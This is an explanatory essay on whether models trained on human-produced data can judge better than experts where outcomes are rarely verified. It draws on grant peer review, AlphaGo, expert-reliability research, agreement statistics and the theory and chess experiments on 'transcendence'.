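# Does training on human-produced data cap AI judgement where verification is sparse?

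## The claim that human data limits AI judgement

Large language models learn first from text that people wrote, then from grades that people or automatic checks give their answers. Computers can easily check many answers in mathematics and programming, and in mathematics the best models already outperform human experts in some ways. Much professional work can't be checked this way. A minister choosing a policy, a doctor facing an unclear diagnosis and an editor with forty manuscripts must all use judgement, which means choosing or ranking options before anyone knows the results. Checks on these choices tend to be rare, late, expensive or disputed, a condition called sparse verification. Researchers disagree about whether a model can do better than the people it learned from when verification is sparse.

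*AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) describes two applicants for research funding. One wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers. There is no established dataset or agreed measure of success, and the applicant might spend the first year creating the conditions for research. The other proposes to study a widely used English-language system and already has data, measures and preliminary results. A panel could reasonably call the English project more feasible, but if panels keep reasoning that way, the small language will stay poorly studied because it was poorly studied before. If a funder used a model to choose between the two and it picked the small-language project, would that be a mistake, or would it reflect something the panel would have missed?

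The obvious way to score a model's judgement is to compare it with that of expert reviewers. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) did this for six models, using 2,267 recent applications to two British research councils. The best model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average score. Its correlation with individual reviewers averaged 0.19, a little below the 0.24 correlation between reviewers. These were fairly small, freely downloadable models, so the results are a poor guide to what the strongest systems can do. The bigger problem is that this method rewards agreement with reviewers, so a model that picked better projects than they do would be marked down wherever it improved on their choices.

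Reviewers' scores are also an unreliable answer key. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They found average reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the applications themselves, between 0.50 and 0.65, below the usual threshold of 0.75 for "good". Earlier studies put the figure for a single reviewer between 0.17 and 0.37, and at those values a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach the threshold. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (2016) reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund the poorer applications 81–82% of the time, but only 33–35% of the time for the top-scoring ones, where agreement matters most. Waiting for results doesn't help much, because funded projects take years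 and rejected ones usually produce nothing to compare them with.

In September 2026 Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) described a British cybersecurity call in which AI rejected half the applications before any human saw them. After a backlash the funder, CRANE, promised to reassess all the rejected applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026). Human reassessment can show where people and the software disagree, but not which was right. The European Research Council's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) forbids reviewers to ask an AI system for any assessment of a proposal's merit. Its reason is that forming judgement is a human responsibility, which doesn't depend on how accurate the system is.

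### Where human judgement enters training

Engineers build a language model in stages, starting with pre-training. In this stage, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 when *p* is one half and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. Human judgement is part of the text the model learns to predict, which includes referee reports, verdicts, editorials and arguments about what deserves funding.

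Experts then write worked examples, which are good answers to sample requests. The model is trained on these with the same loss, so its target becomes a particular person's judgement.

The later stages use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. In reinforcement learning from human preferences, people compare answers and pick the better one. Engineers usually fit a second model to those choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the second model. People no longer have to write a good answer, only to recognise one. In verifiable-reward training, an automatic check supplies the reward, and people only choose the problems and write the check. This kind of training can generate far more data than people supplied. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for formal mathematics,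 began with about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system.

Both kinds of reinforcement learning pair a generator, the model that produces candidate answers, with a verifier, which is anything that accepts, rejects or scores them. A verifier can be a proof checker, a test suite, a grant panel or a learned judge, which is itself a trained model.

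### Three limits that people run together

"Human data caps the model" can mean that the model cannot do better than the people it imitates. We call this the imitation limit. For example, if the reports in its training text all favour projects that already have data, the model will favour them too.

The claim can also mean that a model cannot exceed the people who label its answers. This limit is probably higher than one set by what people can write, because people can often recognise a better argument than any they could have written. But training on their labels can undo earlier gains. For example, a model might learn from its training text that neglected languages are worth studying, then learn not to suggest studying them because its raters prefer safe projects.

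The verifier limit comes from whatever selects and rewards outputs. Human raters are verifiers, so the two limits overlap, but a verifier can also fail in ways that no rater intended. A test suite leaves some cases untested, and a learned judge may match its raters' choices on ordinary proposals but give meaningless scores to unusual ones. If a funder rewards a model for picking projects that gather citations, the model will get good at picking highly cited projects, which may not be the best ones, and a bigger generator will not fix that.

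Fixing one of these does not fix the other two, and most of the arguments below are about only one or two of them.

### Arguments for a cap

David Silver and Richard Sutton, both prominent in reinforcement learning, mainly criticise what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert scores a health plan or a proposed experiment before it is carried out. They write that such rewards usually lead to an "impenetrable ceiling" (the labeller limit), because the model cannot discover strategies that the rater undervalues. They propose using grounded rewards instead, which measure consequences. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by eating a cake and reporting how it tastes, whereas marking the recipe would be prejudgement.

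They use history to argue that imitating human thought limits a model. A system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, one from 1,000 years ago by God, and one from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these explanations by testing hypotheses against the world. The argument is that a model without such contact becomes an "echo chamber". This history shows that somebody had to gather new evidence, but it doesn't quite show that a very good reader of the existing written evidence could have gone no further.

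Their remedy is also weakest where verification is sparse. They propose a reward function that combines grounded signals, such as exam results, profit, resting heart rate and carbon dioxide levels, to suit a user's goal and adapts to feedback from the user. But they concede that a new drug still needs trials that nobody can finish overnight. And a science agent could hardly tell from a global carbon dioxide reading which of its hundred suggestions had helped.

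Sutton goes further in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). He argues that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and that they have no goal, so nothing makes one answer right and another wrong. Patel objected that predicting the next token is a goal, and that a model could be given the goal of solving hard mathematics problems, since one had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that predicting tokens doesn't influence them, and that mathematics is different because it is closer to computation and planning, while the empirical world "has to be learned". His account is a fair description of pre-training, but it fits the later stages less well, because any reward gives the model something to aim at. The dispute is then about whether the reward is a good one.

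Patel also asked how a system could learn from something like a start-up, which might pay off once in ten years. Sutton's answer was temporal-difference learning, in which the system keeps a running prediction of the final outcome and any step that raises the prediction is rewarded at once. In chess, for example, capturing a piece raises the expected chance of winning. This method deals with delay, but it deals less well with scarcity, because the system needs finished cases to make its predictions accurate, and these are much scarcer for start-ups than for chess.

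Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has a milder version of this worry. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he put the chance of reaching a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. His "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty" concerned tasks that nobody can easily verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel. He was still "almost certain" of getting there, because skills learned on checkable tasks already carry over to others. He compared this with the early GPT models, which generalised badly when trained on narrow collections of text and generalised broadly only after training on a wide range of internet text. He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same path as it spreads beyond competition mathematics and code. He can imagine a partial failure,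 in which models master everything checkable and much of that skill transfers, but not all. He gave Patel no measurement of how much transfers now, although his confidence depends on it.

### Arguments against a cap

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, disputes the basis of the imitation limit. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, points out that predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two large primes, each followed by its factors. The author picked the primes and multiplied them, which is easy, but a model reading from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it. Similarly, researchers write the results section of a paper by recording what their experiment found, while a perfect predictor would have to foresee it. The argument also applies to human errors, since an actress who can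 guess exactly which mistakes someone will make, and then acts them out, need not be equally error-prone herself.

So the training objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. Commenters on the essay mostly accepted that conclusion but attacked a bolder sentence, which presents it as mathematical truth that the GPT task is harder than being a human. One relevant objection was that the best score an objective permits is weak evidence of the score a particular system will reach. No one expects a language model to factor enormous numbers just because doing so would lower its loss.

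The argument also counters part of Sutton's complaint. Text records what people said, but some of it describes what happened, so pre-training does contain some ground truth about the world. The online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* develops this point in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, using the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe. Brahe recorded the position of Mars night after night but never found the law behind it. A model that had to predict his next entry would do better the more it understood planetary motion, including when Mars would appear to reverse direction, and Brahe's ignorance would not limit it. The companion adds that a model could also surpass humans more simply, as a student can learn a teacher's methods and apply them faster and with fewer mistakes. Theorists have worked out conditions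 under which a model outscores every individual it imitates.

This is a claim about what is possible in principle, and the companion is open about the gap. Its answer, drafted in early 2025, calls the language models of the time "not quite there yet", and a note mentions studies in which models trained on orbital trajectories failed to apply Newtonian mechanics. That is uncomfortably close to the Brahe example. (Another note adds that AI systems have since begun to do novel mathematical work.)

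Grant decisions raise two further difficulties. First, the written record of research funding contains many verdicts but almost nothing about what the rejected projects would have found, whereas Brahe's journal has an entry for every clear night. Second, a model that has worked out which proposal will succeed, and is then asked to continue a referee's report, does best at its training task by writing what the referee would have written. Later stages of training have to draw out the better answer, and those stages are limited by their labellers and verifiers.

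### What Go settles

Both sides cite DeepMind's programs for the board game Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a network trained on 30 million positions from human games until it predicted the human move 57.0% of the time. A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the network that only imitated. The full system, AlphaGo, added lookahead search and beat the European champion 5–0. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

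AlphaGo began with human data and came to play better than any human, which counts against the view that starting from human data limits the final result. Within the full program, the network trained to imitate human moves was better at proposing moves than the stronger self-trained network, presumably because people consider a varied set of promising moves. For judging positions, however, estimates derived from the outcomes of self-play games worked better.

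AlphaGo Zero used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) report that it started from random play and, after three days and 4.9 million games against itself, won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. They also trained an identical network on human moves. That network predicted professional play more accurately, but the self-taught network was beating it within the first day of training. Agreement with an expert panel may therefore be a poor measure of a model's judgement. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero later won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a similar program that used human data. Master also used hand-designed features, so that margin doesn't isolate the effect of learning from human data. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attributed the program's strength to its being "no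 longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

In place of that knowledge, it had the rules of Go, which score every finished game exactly and automatically, however strange the moves, without human judges. Silver and Sutton themselves say that agents of this kind never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended ones with many vague rewards. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026), a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, draws the same distinction in terms of data. A game program can generate positions automatically, choose which to learn from, and trust every result equally. For language models, by contrast, people have to write the text, its quality depends on their incentives, and even synthetic text comes from models that learned from people. The post concludes that language models will always need human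 contributions. That may well be right, but a system that needs people's knowledge can still judge better than they do, as AlphaGo's history shows.

The scarcity of outcomes is harder to get around. Hesselberg and colleagues studied four Norwegian funders that handled 28,573 applications between 2013 and 2024. AlphaGo Zero played more than a hundred times as many games in three days, and each game had a known winner. When a funder rejects an application, nobody ever finds out how the project would have turned out.

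## Deciding what would count as surpassing the experts

Anyone testing whether a model judges better than experts must first choose a standard to measure both against, because some standards can't show that the model is better even when it is. The main options are to compare the model's choices with the experts' choices, an institution's decisions, or later outcomes.

Agreement with experts is the easiest test to arrange. It takes a set of options and some experts willing to rank them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models this way on AI safety research proposals. A high score suggests that a model has learned much of what the experts know but, as with Yusuf's comparison with grant reviewers, it can't by itself show that the model has surpassed them.

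An institution's verdict is a decision it has already recorded, such as which applications a funder approved. These records cover thousands of cases and pool many people's opinions, so a model that predicts them better than a single reviewer has learned something the reviewer hasn't. But the model has learned how the institution chooses, which may not be how the institution should choose. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models to guess which tier of journal had published a paper, and they treat the tier as a proxy for the paper's quality, not as its true quality.

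A model can outright beat the experts only when both are judged against the later outcome, since neither decides the correct answer. Forecasts of public events come close to this ideal. Elsewhere the outcome is usually a proxy. *TastyBench*, for example, uses citation counts and notes that this measure may be flawed. A sensible choice can also turn out badly through bad luck, so a single result tells us little about the quality of the choice.

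Outcomes also tend to be missing for the options nobody took. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, describe a personnel manager who hires only applicants with high test scores. The manager never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed. If the new hires also get excellent mentors, their good work is partly due to the mentors. A funder has both problems, because rejected projects leave no results and the money helps the funded ones succeed.

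### What agreement can hide

Suppose two experts answer yes-or-no questions about research proposals. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree on 68% of questions, because both are right on 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). A perfect judge agrees with each expert 80% of the time, because it agrees whenever that expert is right.

In this case agreement is evidence of accuracy. A judge who is right with probability *m*, and whose errors are also independent, agrees with each expert on a share 0.8*m* + 0.2(1 − *m*) = 0.2 + 0.6*m* of questions. That share rises with *m*, so 74% agreement would mean 90% accuracy. A model that agreed with each expert more often than the two agreed with each other would be more accurate than either.

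But experts in one field read the same journals and often had the same teachers, so they are likely to share some errors. Suppose that on one question in ten a common misconception leads every expert to the same wrong answer. On the remaining questions each expert errs independently, one time in nine. Each is still right 80% of the time, but the scores now look very different:

| Judge | Questions right | Agreement with an expert |
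|---|---|---|
| A second expert | 80% | 82% |
| A perfect judge | 100% | 80% |
| Has the shared misconception but makes no other errors | 90% | 90% |
| Has the shared misconception and errs on one in seven of the other questions | 77% | 80% |

The perfect judge now agrees with an expert less often than a second expert does, and ties with a judge who is worse than both. The highest-scoring judge has copied the field's consensus, including the misconception, but not the experts' individual slips. That judge is better than any single expert, so high agreement has some value. But someone who sees only the right-hand column can't tell which judge is which, and training a perfect judge to agree more with experts would teach it the misconception.

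Taking a majority vote among more experts removes only the individual slips. If their errors are independent, a majority of three such experts is right 90% of the time, and a majority of five 94%. If they share the misconception, even a majority of a thousand is wrong on that tenth of the questions.

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, worked out when agreement alone can prove that a model is better than the people who labelled the test. They first show that the labellers' average accuracy can't be much higher than the square root of the rate at which pairs of them agree. (This assumes that one labeller being right doesn't make another less likely to be right.) For the two independent experts above, that ceiling is √0.68, or about 82%. They then show that a model's true accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with the reference answers, provided that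 when the reference is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the mistake. If that rate is above the labellers' ceiling, the model is more accurate than the labellers are on average. A perfect judge would agree with a single expert 80% of the time and fail this test, but would agree with the majority of three experts 90% of the time and pass.

Xu and colleagues applied the method to existing language benchmarks and concluded that several models were very probably better than the average annotator, if the assumptions held. The assumption about repeated mistakes is doubtful when a model learned from the same kind of people who wrote the test answers. A model that has picked up their misconceptions will repeat them, so its agreement with the annotators will overstate its accuracy.

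Disagreement among experts also hides bad judges. When two experts give opposite answers, a coin flip is certain to match one of them. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, show the effect with 500 chest X-rays, each labelled by five radiologists. They scored three other radiologists and several recent models against the majority label, using F1, a measure that penalises both missed findings and false alarms. In spotting support devices, the other radiologists scored 0.98 where the labellers were unanimous, more than 22 points ahead of Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1. Where the labellers split three to two, the other radiologists fell to 0.72, while the models stayed at about 0.76. The radiologists lost their lead because the majority label was less reliable on these images, not because the models had improved.

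Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement. That seems right. Keeping only the cases on which experts agree would leave out the decisions where better judgement would be most valuable, because grant reviewers agree least about the strongest applications.

### How reliable the experts are

How much this matters depends on how good the experts are. Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career documenting flawed intuitions, and Gary Klein, who studied fire commanders whose quick decisions were usually good, set out to argue about expert intuition and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they conclude that it deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must offer valid cues, meaning stable links between what the expert can observe and what happens next, and the expert must have a proper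 chance to learn them through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some can spot a dangerous infection before the blood test does. Stock pickers don't, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already be reflected in it. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decision making exists, but only under particular conditions.

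Kahneman and Klein argue that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold, because a wrong intuition feels much like a right one. Reputation isn't always a better guide. Klein's school usually identifies experts by asking their colleagues, which works for fire captains because their colleagues can see how far the fire spread. Grant reviewers and their colleagues rarely find out what became of the applications the reviewers marked down. A panel chosen by reputation may therefore consist of reviewers whose colleagues share their opinions.

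Feedback can also mislead. Hogarth and colleagues call a learning environment "kind" when feedback is accurate and plentiful, and "wicked" when it is poor, misleading or missing. They retell a story about an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before the symptoms were clear. He felt patients' tongues to make the diagnosis, and his predictions came true because his hands carried the infection from one patient to the next. Judged by later outcomes, his record was perfect, and a model trained on his case notes could have matched it. So outcomes are a fair test of a judgement only if the judgement doesn't help cause them.

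Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of experts' predictions against outcomes. Between 1984 and 2003 he collected 28,000 predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts, including officials, professors and journalists. According to his summary, *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, the experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance and usually less accurate than simple extrapolation. Kahneman and Klein concluded from this that long-term political forecasting is impossible.

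Tetlock later took a milder view of the study. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2022–23), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues point out that it never showed experts to be no better than dart-throwing chimps. They also scored answers to some leftover questions, asked in 1988 and 1997, about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. The samples were small and the definition of a specialist was crude, so the details may not hold up. Still, someone who is reliable on one kind of question may not be reliable on another.

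Beating experts may also be a low bar. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared professionals with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the professionals did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. The professionals' inconsistency explains much of this. In a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinicians judged from a personality test whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's judgements, and the model was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. He could tell only because he had diagnoses that didn't come from those clinicians.

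A test of a language model against experts should therefore also include a simple rule, such as "fund the applicants with the best track record". If the rule also beats the experts, the model's win is weak evidence of good judgement. If neither beats the experts, the outcome may be too unpredictable for any judge to do better, whatever it learned from.

### Reading a kappa of 0.17

The figure people most often quote against peer review comes from *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010), which pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.21). That mean uses 26 of the 70 reliability figures collected. The other 44 were correlation measures, and their mean was also low, at 0.34. Larger studies tended to find less agreement, so Bornmann and colleagues consider reports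 of high agreement less credible.

Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept their usual acceptance rate but chose at random. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If two reviewers each accept half of all papers, *p*ₑ is 0.5, and a kappa of 0.17 means that they agree on 58.5% of papers. If each accepts only a fifth, *p*ₑ is 0.68, and the same kappa means that they agree on 73%. Raw agreement rates are therefore hard to compare between a lenient journal and a strict one.

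If half of the correct answers are yes, the two independent experts in the worked example have a kappa of 0.36, about twice the 0.17 for peer reviewers. A kappa of 0.17 would fit reviewers who are each right about 71% of the time. This assumes that every paper has a right answer and that reviewers' errors are independent, and neither assumption is safe. Reviewers who share misconceptions could be right less than 71% of the time. Reviewers could also disagree without either being wrong, if one cares about originality and the other about method.

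### How many cases a test needs

Even a good measure gives a noisy score on a small test. If a judge's true accuracy is *p*, its score on *N* independent cases has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). TASTE has 92 pairs, and the best model scored 60%. The standard error is therefore √(0.6 × 0.4/92), or about 5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 50% to 70%. On a test of that size, a judge whose true accuracy is 60% would score significantly above chance only about half the time. Reusing a proposal in several pairs increases the uncertainty, because those pairs aren't independent.

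Comparing two judges takes far more cases. Suppose one has a true accuracy of 60% and the other 55%. The usual standard is a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting one that is (the power). The number of cases for each judge is then

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,500.

Giving both judges the same cases can help, because only the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong show which judge is better. If those make up 20% of the total, about 630 shared cases are enough.

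Unreliable answer keys push the number of cases needed back up. If the key is a single expert who is right 80% of the time, with errors independent of both judges' errors, the judges would agree with it 56% and 53% of the time. The gap between them shrinks from five points to three, and the test needs about 4,300 cases for each judge. Few experts have time to rank that many proposals. An institution's records can supply that many cases, which is one reason researchers use them despite their faults.

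### Dates and order

Every test should use items dated after the model's training data ends, because otherwise the model may recall the answer from training. Gong and colleagues used only papers published after 30 June 2025. They call this a control, not a guarantee, because developers don't disclose everything they train on. Many papers also circulate as drafts for years before a journal publishes them, so a draft may be in the training data even when the published version is too recent. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a study of finance and accounting papers, checks for this more directly. It counts the papers whose journal GPT-4o could name, then compares their submission and online dates with the model's knowledge cutoff of 1 October 2023. It also repeats the main analysis adjusting for the model's self-reported knowledge. The tester also has to block web search, because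 the model could use it to look up answers regardless of the training cutoff.

The other essential check is to show each pair of options in both orders, because randomising the order is only a partial fix. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026) randomised which of two search systems appeared on the left when experts rated their results. This stops a preference for one side from favouring either system, but it doesn't reveal how often position decided the answer. Suppose a model picks whichever proposal comes first in 30% of pairs, regardless of merit, and is right on 65% of the rest. In random order it scores about 60%, and that score doesn't show that position decided almost a third of its answers. Swapping the order exposes those pairs, because the model's answer flips. The tester can then give each flipped pair half a mark and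 report how many there were.

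## What a model can learn from human text alone

Language models begin by imitating what people wrote, and it isn't obvious that imitation could produce better judgement than those people had. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) works out when it can, at least in a simplified setting. The paper defines "transcendence" as a model scoring higher than every individual whose output it learned from. Whether a model does this depends on how its users draw answers from it, as well as on what it has learned.

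### Copying the experts exactly

Suppose that *k* experts answer the same questions, and that each training example comes from an expert picked at random. Given a question *x*, expert *i* gives the answer *y* with probability *fᵢ*(*y*|*x*). Each answer earns a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and an expert's score *R*(*fᵢ*) is the average reward over the test questions. A model *m* transcends the experts if

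*R*(*m*) > max *R*(*fᵢ*),

where the maximum is the score of the best expert.

The training loss is the same as in pre-training, and it is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer appears in the data. With unlimited data, and a network flexible enough to fit anything, the model becomes the average of the experts:

*m*(*y*|*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ *fᵢ*(*y*|*x*)

The expected reward is linear in these probabilities, meaning that each answer contributes its reward multiplied by its probability. Averaging the experts' probabilities therefore averages their scores:

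*R*(*m*) = (1/*k*) Σ *R*(*fᵢ*) ≤ max *R*(*fᵢ*)

A model that copies three referees perfectly behaves like someone who picks one of them at random for each proposal and gives that referee's answer. If the referees judge 50%, 60% and 70% of proposals correctly, the model judges 60% correctly. Its accuracy is the average of theirs, so it can't be higher than the best referee's. More data or a bigger network wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes unlimited data and network size.

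### Taking the most likely answer

Nobody has to draw answers from the model at those probabilities, though. Language models have a setting called temperature, written τ, which controls how strongly they favour their most probable answer. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 nothing changes. If a model gives "fund" a probability of 60% and "reject" 40%, then at τ = 0.5 it answers "fund" 69% of the time, and at τ = 0.1 it does so 98% of the time. Near zero it always gives its most probable answer. (Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula in their proofs, with the same result near zero.)

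When a model copies many experts, its most probable answer is the one most of them would give, so sampling at a low temperature amounts to taking a vote. If three independent judges are each right on 60% of yes-or-no questions, all three are right on 21.6% of questions (0.6³) and exactly two are right on 43.2% (3 × 0.6² × 0.4), so the majority is right on 64.8%. With 101 such judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time. A model that had copied all 101 would still be right only 60% of the time if sampled at a temperature of 1.

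Zhang and colleagues prove that low-temperature sampling lets a model outperform the best expert it learned from (transcendence) exactly when always giving the most probable answer would beat that expert. One expert can be enough. For example, an editor might pick the best of four manuscripts 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that has copied this editor picks the best manuscript every time when sampled at a temperature near zero.

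A group of specialists can also meet the condition. Suppose ten referees are each always right in their own field and guess among four options everywhere else. Each is right on 32.5% of questions across the ten fields. Within any one field, the combined model assigns a probability of 32.5% to the right answer and 22.5% to each wrong answer, so its most probable answer is always right.

These gains all depend on the judges' errors being scattered across questions. Suppose the judges are still right 60% of the time on average, but one question in five is misleading. Each judge has a 20% chance of being right on the misleading questions and a 70% chance on the others.

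| | One judge | Majority of 3 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judges, no misleading questions | 60% | 64.8% | 98% |
| With misleading questions: ordinary ones | 70% | 78.4% | almost 100% |
| With misleading questions: misleading ones | 20% | 10.4% | almost 0% |
| With misleading questions: all | 60% | 64.8% | 80% |

A majority vote of three judges is right 64.8% of the time whether or not there are misleading questions, so the problem can't be detected from the accuracy of a small panel. When there are misleading questions, adding judges raises the vote's accuracy to 80% but no further, and on those questions the vote is less accurate than a single judge. A model sampled at τ = 1 would answer the misleading questions correctly one time in five, and lowering the temperature almost eliminates the correct answer. This matters for a funder because the case for the small-language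 project might appear in the training text only as a minority opinion.

### Chess players rated 1000

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on chess, where ratings measure skill directly. They started with about a billion games from the website Lichess and made training sets limited to players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. On each set they trained a network of 50 million parameters to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The training data included no images of the board, rules or player ratings. Each network then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three levels of difficulty, and lost any game in which it couldn't produce a legal move within five attempts.

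At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They outperformed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. The researchers used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each possible move. The low temperature raised the 1000 model's chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Weak players make many reasonable moves and then lose the game with a blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, no single blunder is common in the training data, and a low temperature makes the model less likely to play any of them.

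This may also explain why the 1500 model failed to improve. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player with random errors added, but that more than random errors separates a 1500-rated player from a 2000-rated one. The 1500-rated players may all be missing the same ideas, which a vote among them couldn't supply. To check, the researchers measured how varied the moves were in common positions, using entropy scaled from 0 (everyone plays the same move) to 1 (every legal move is equally common). On average, moves were most varied in the games of players rated up to 1000 and least varied in those of players rated up to 1500.

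That fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because there were only three datasets and the measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat. A limit on how well networks of this size can play without a board would explain equally well why two models stopped near 1500 and the third didn't pass it. All three had 50 million parameters, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

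A further problem is that the theory assumes every expert can answer every question, but most positions after about move 15 appear in the data only once, so there is no vote on that exact position. The network has to pool moves from positions it treats as similar. Zhang and colleagues found that its internal representations reflected which side was ahead, which suggests that it does some pooling of this kind. Grant applications are like those later positions, since each is unique and has only a few reviews. A model judging an application has to draw on reviews of similar ones, and it may give a proposal unlike any other the verdict that suits the most similar conventional proposal.

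Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't devise.

### Averaging, routing and combining

A model can outscore its sources in ways other than a vote. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe three ways to outscore them: averaging out errors, routing each question to the right specialist, and combining what different specialists know. They tested all three in an invented world, which they built by replacing the names in a real network of Wikidata facts with fictional ones. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs about this world, in sentences such as "The employer of A is B", and a language model trained on the paragraphs had to complete the facts. Because the names were fictional, the model couldn't have learned the facts anywhere else.

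Averaging experts' answers works if their errors are independent. In one experiment, each expert got only 20% of the facts right. A model trained on data from 100 of these experts got more than 80% right when it always gave its most probable answer, but roughly 20% when sampled at a temperature of 1.

This result differs from the table above, in which judges who are right 20% of the time produce a majority that is almost always wrong, because here there are more wrong answers to choose from. If 20 experts out of 100 name the right country and the other 80 scatter their answers over forty countries, the right one wins easily. On a yes-or-no question, all 80 give the same wrong answer. A vote can therefore work with less accurate judges when an editor has to pick the best of forty manuscripts than when the editor has to accept or reject one, provided that the errors are random.

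Routing doesn't need independent errors. It needs experts to write more about the subjects they understand. For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues show that the model can beat both only if

E[(*r*ₐ − *r*_b)(*g*ₐ − *g*_b)] > 0,

where *r* is an expert's expected reward on a question, *g* is the share of the text on that question which the expert wrote, and E is the average over test questions. In other words, whoever is better on a question should tend to have written more about it.

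Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's. On a test split equally between the fields, each scores 70%. If they write equal amounts about both fields, a model that copies them also scores 70%. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, the model scores 86% (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50%). It outperforms both experts without needing a low temperature. The proof that a perfect copy can't outperform the best expert doesn't apply here, because it holds only when every expert contributes equally to every question.

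In the invented world, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 subjects and gave each expert correct knowledge of only 1% or 10% of the total. When there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew, the model was almost perfectly accurate. Its accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about subjects they didn't understand.

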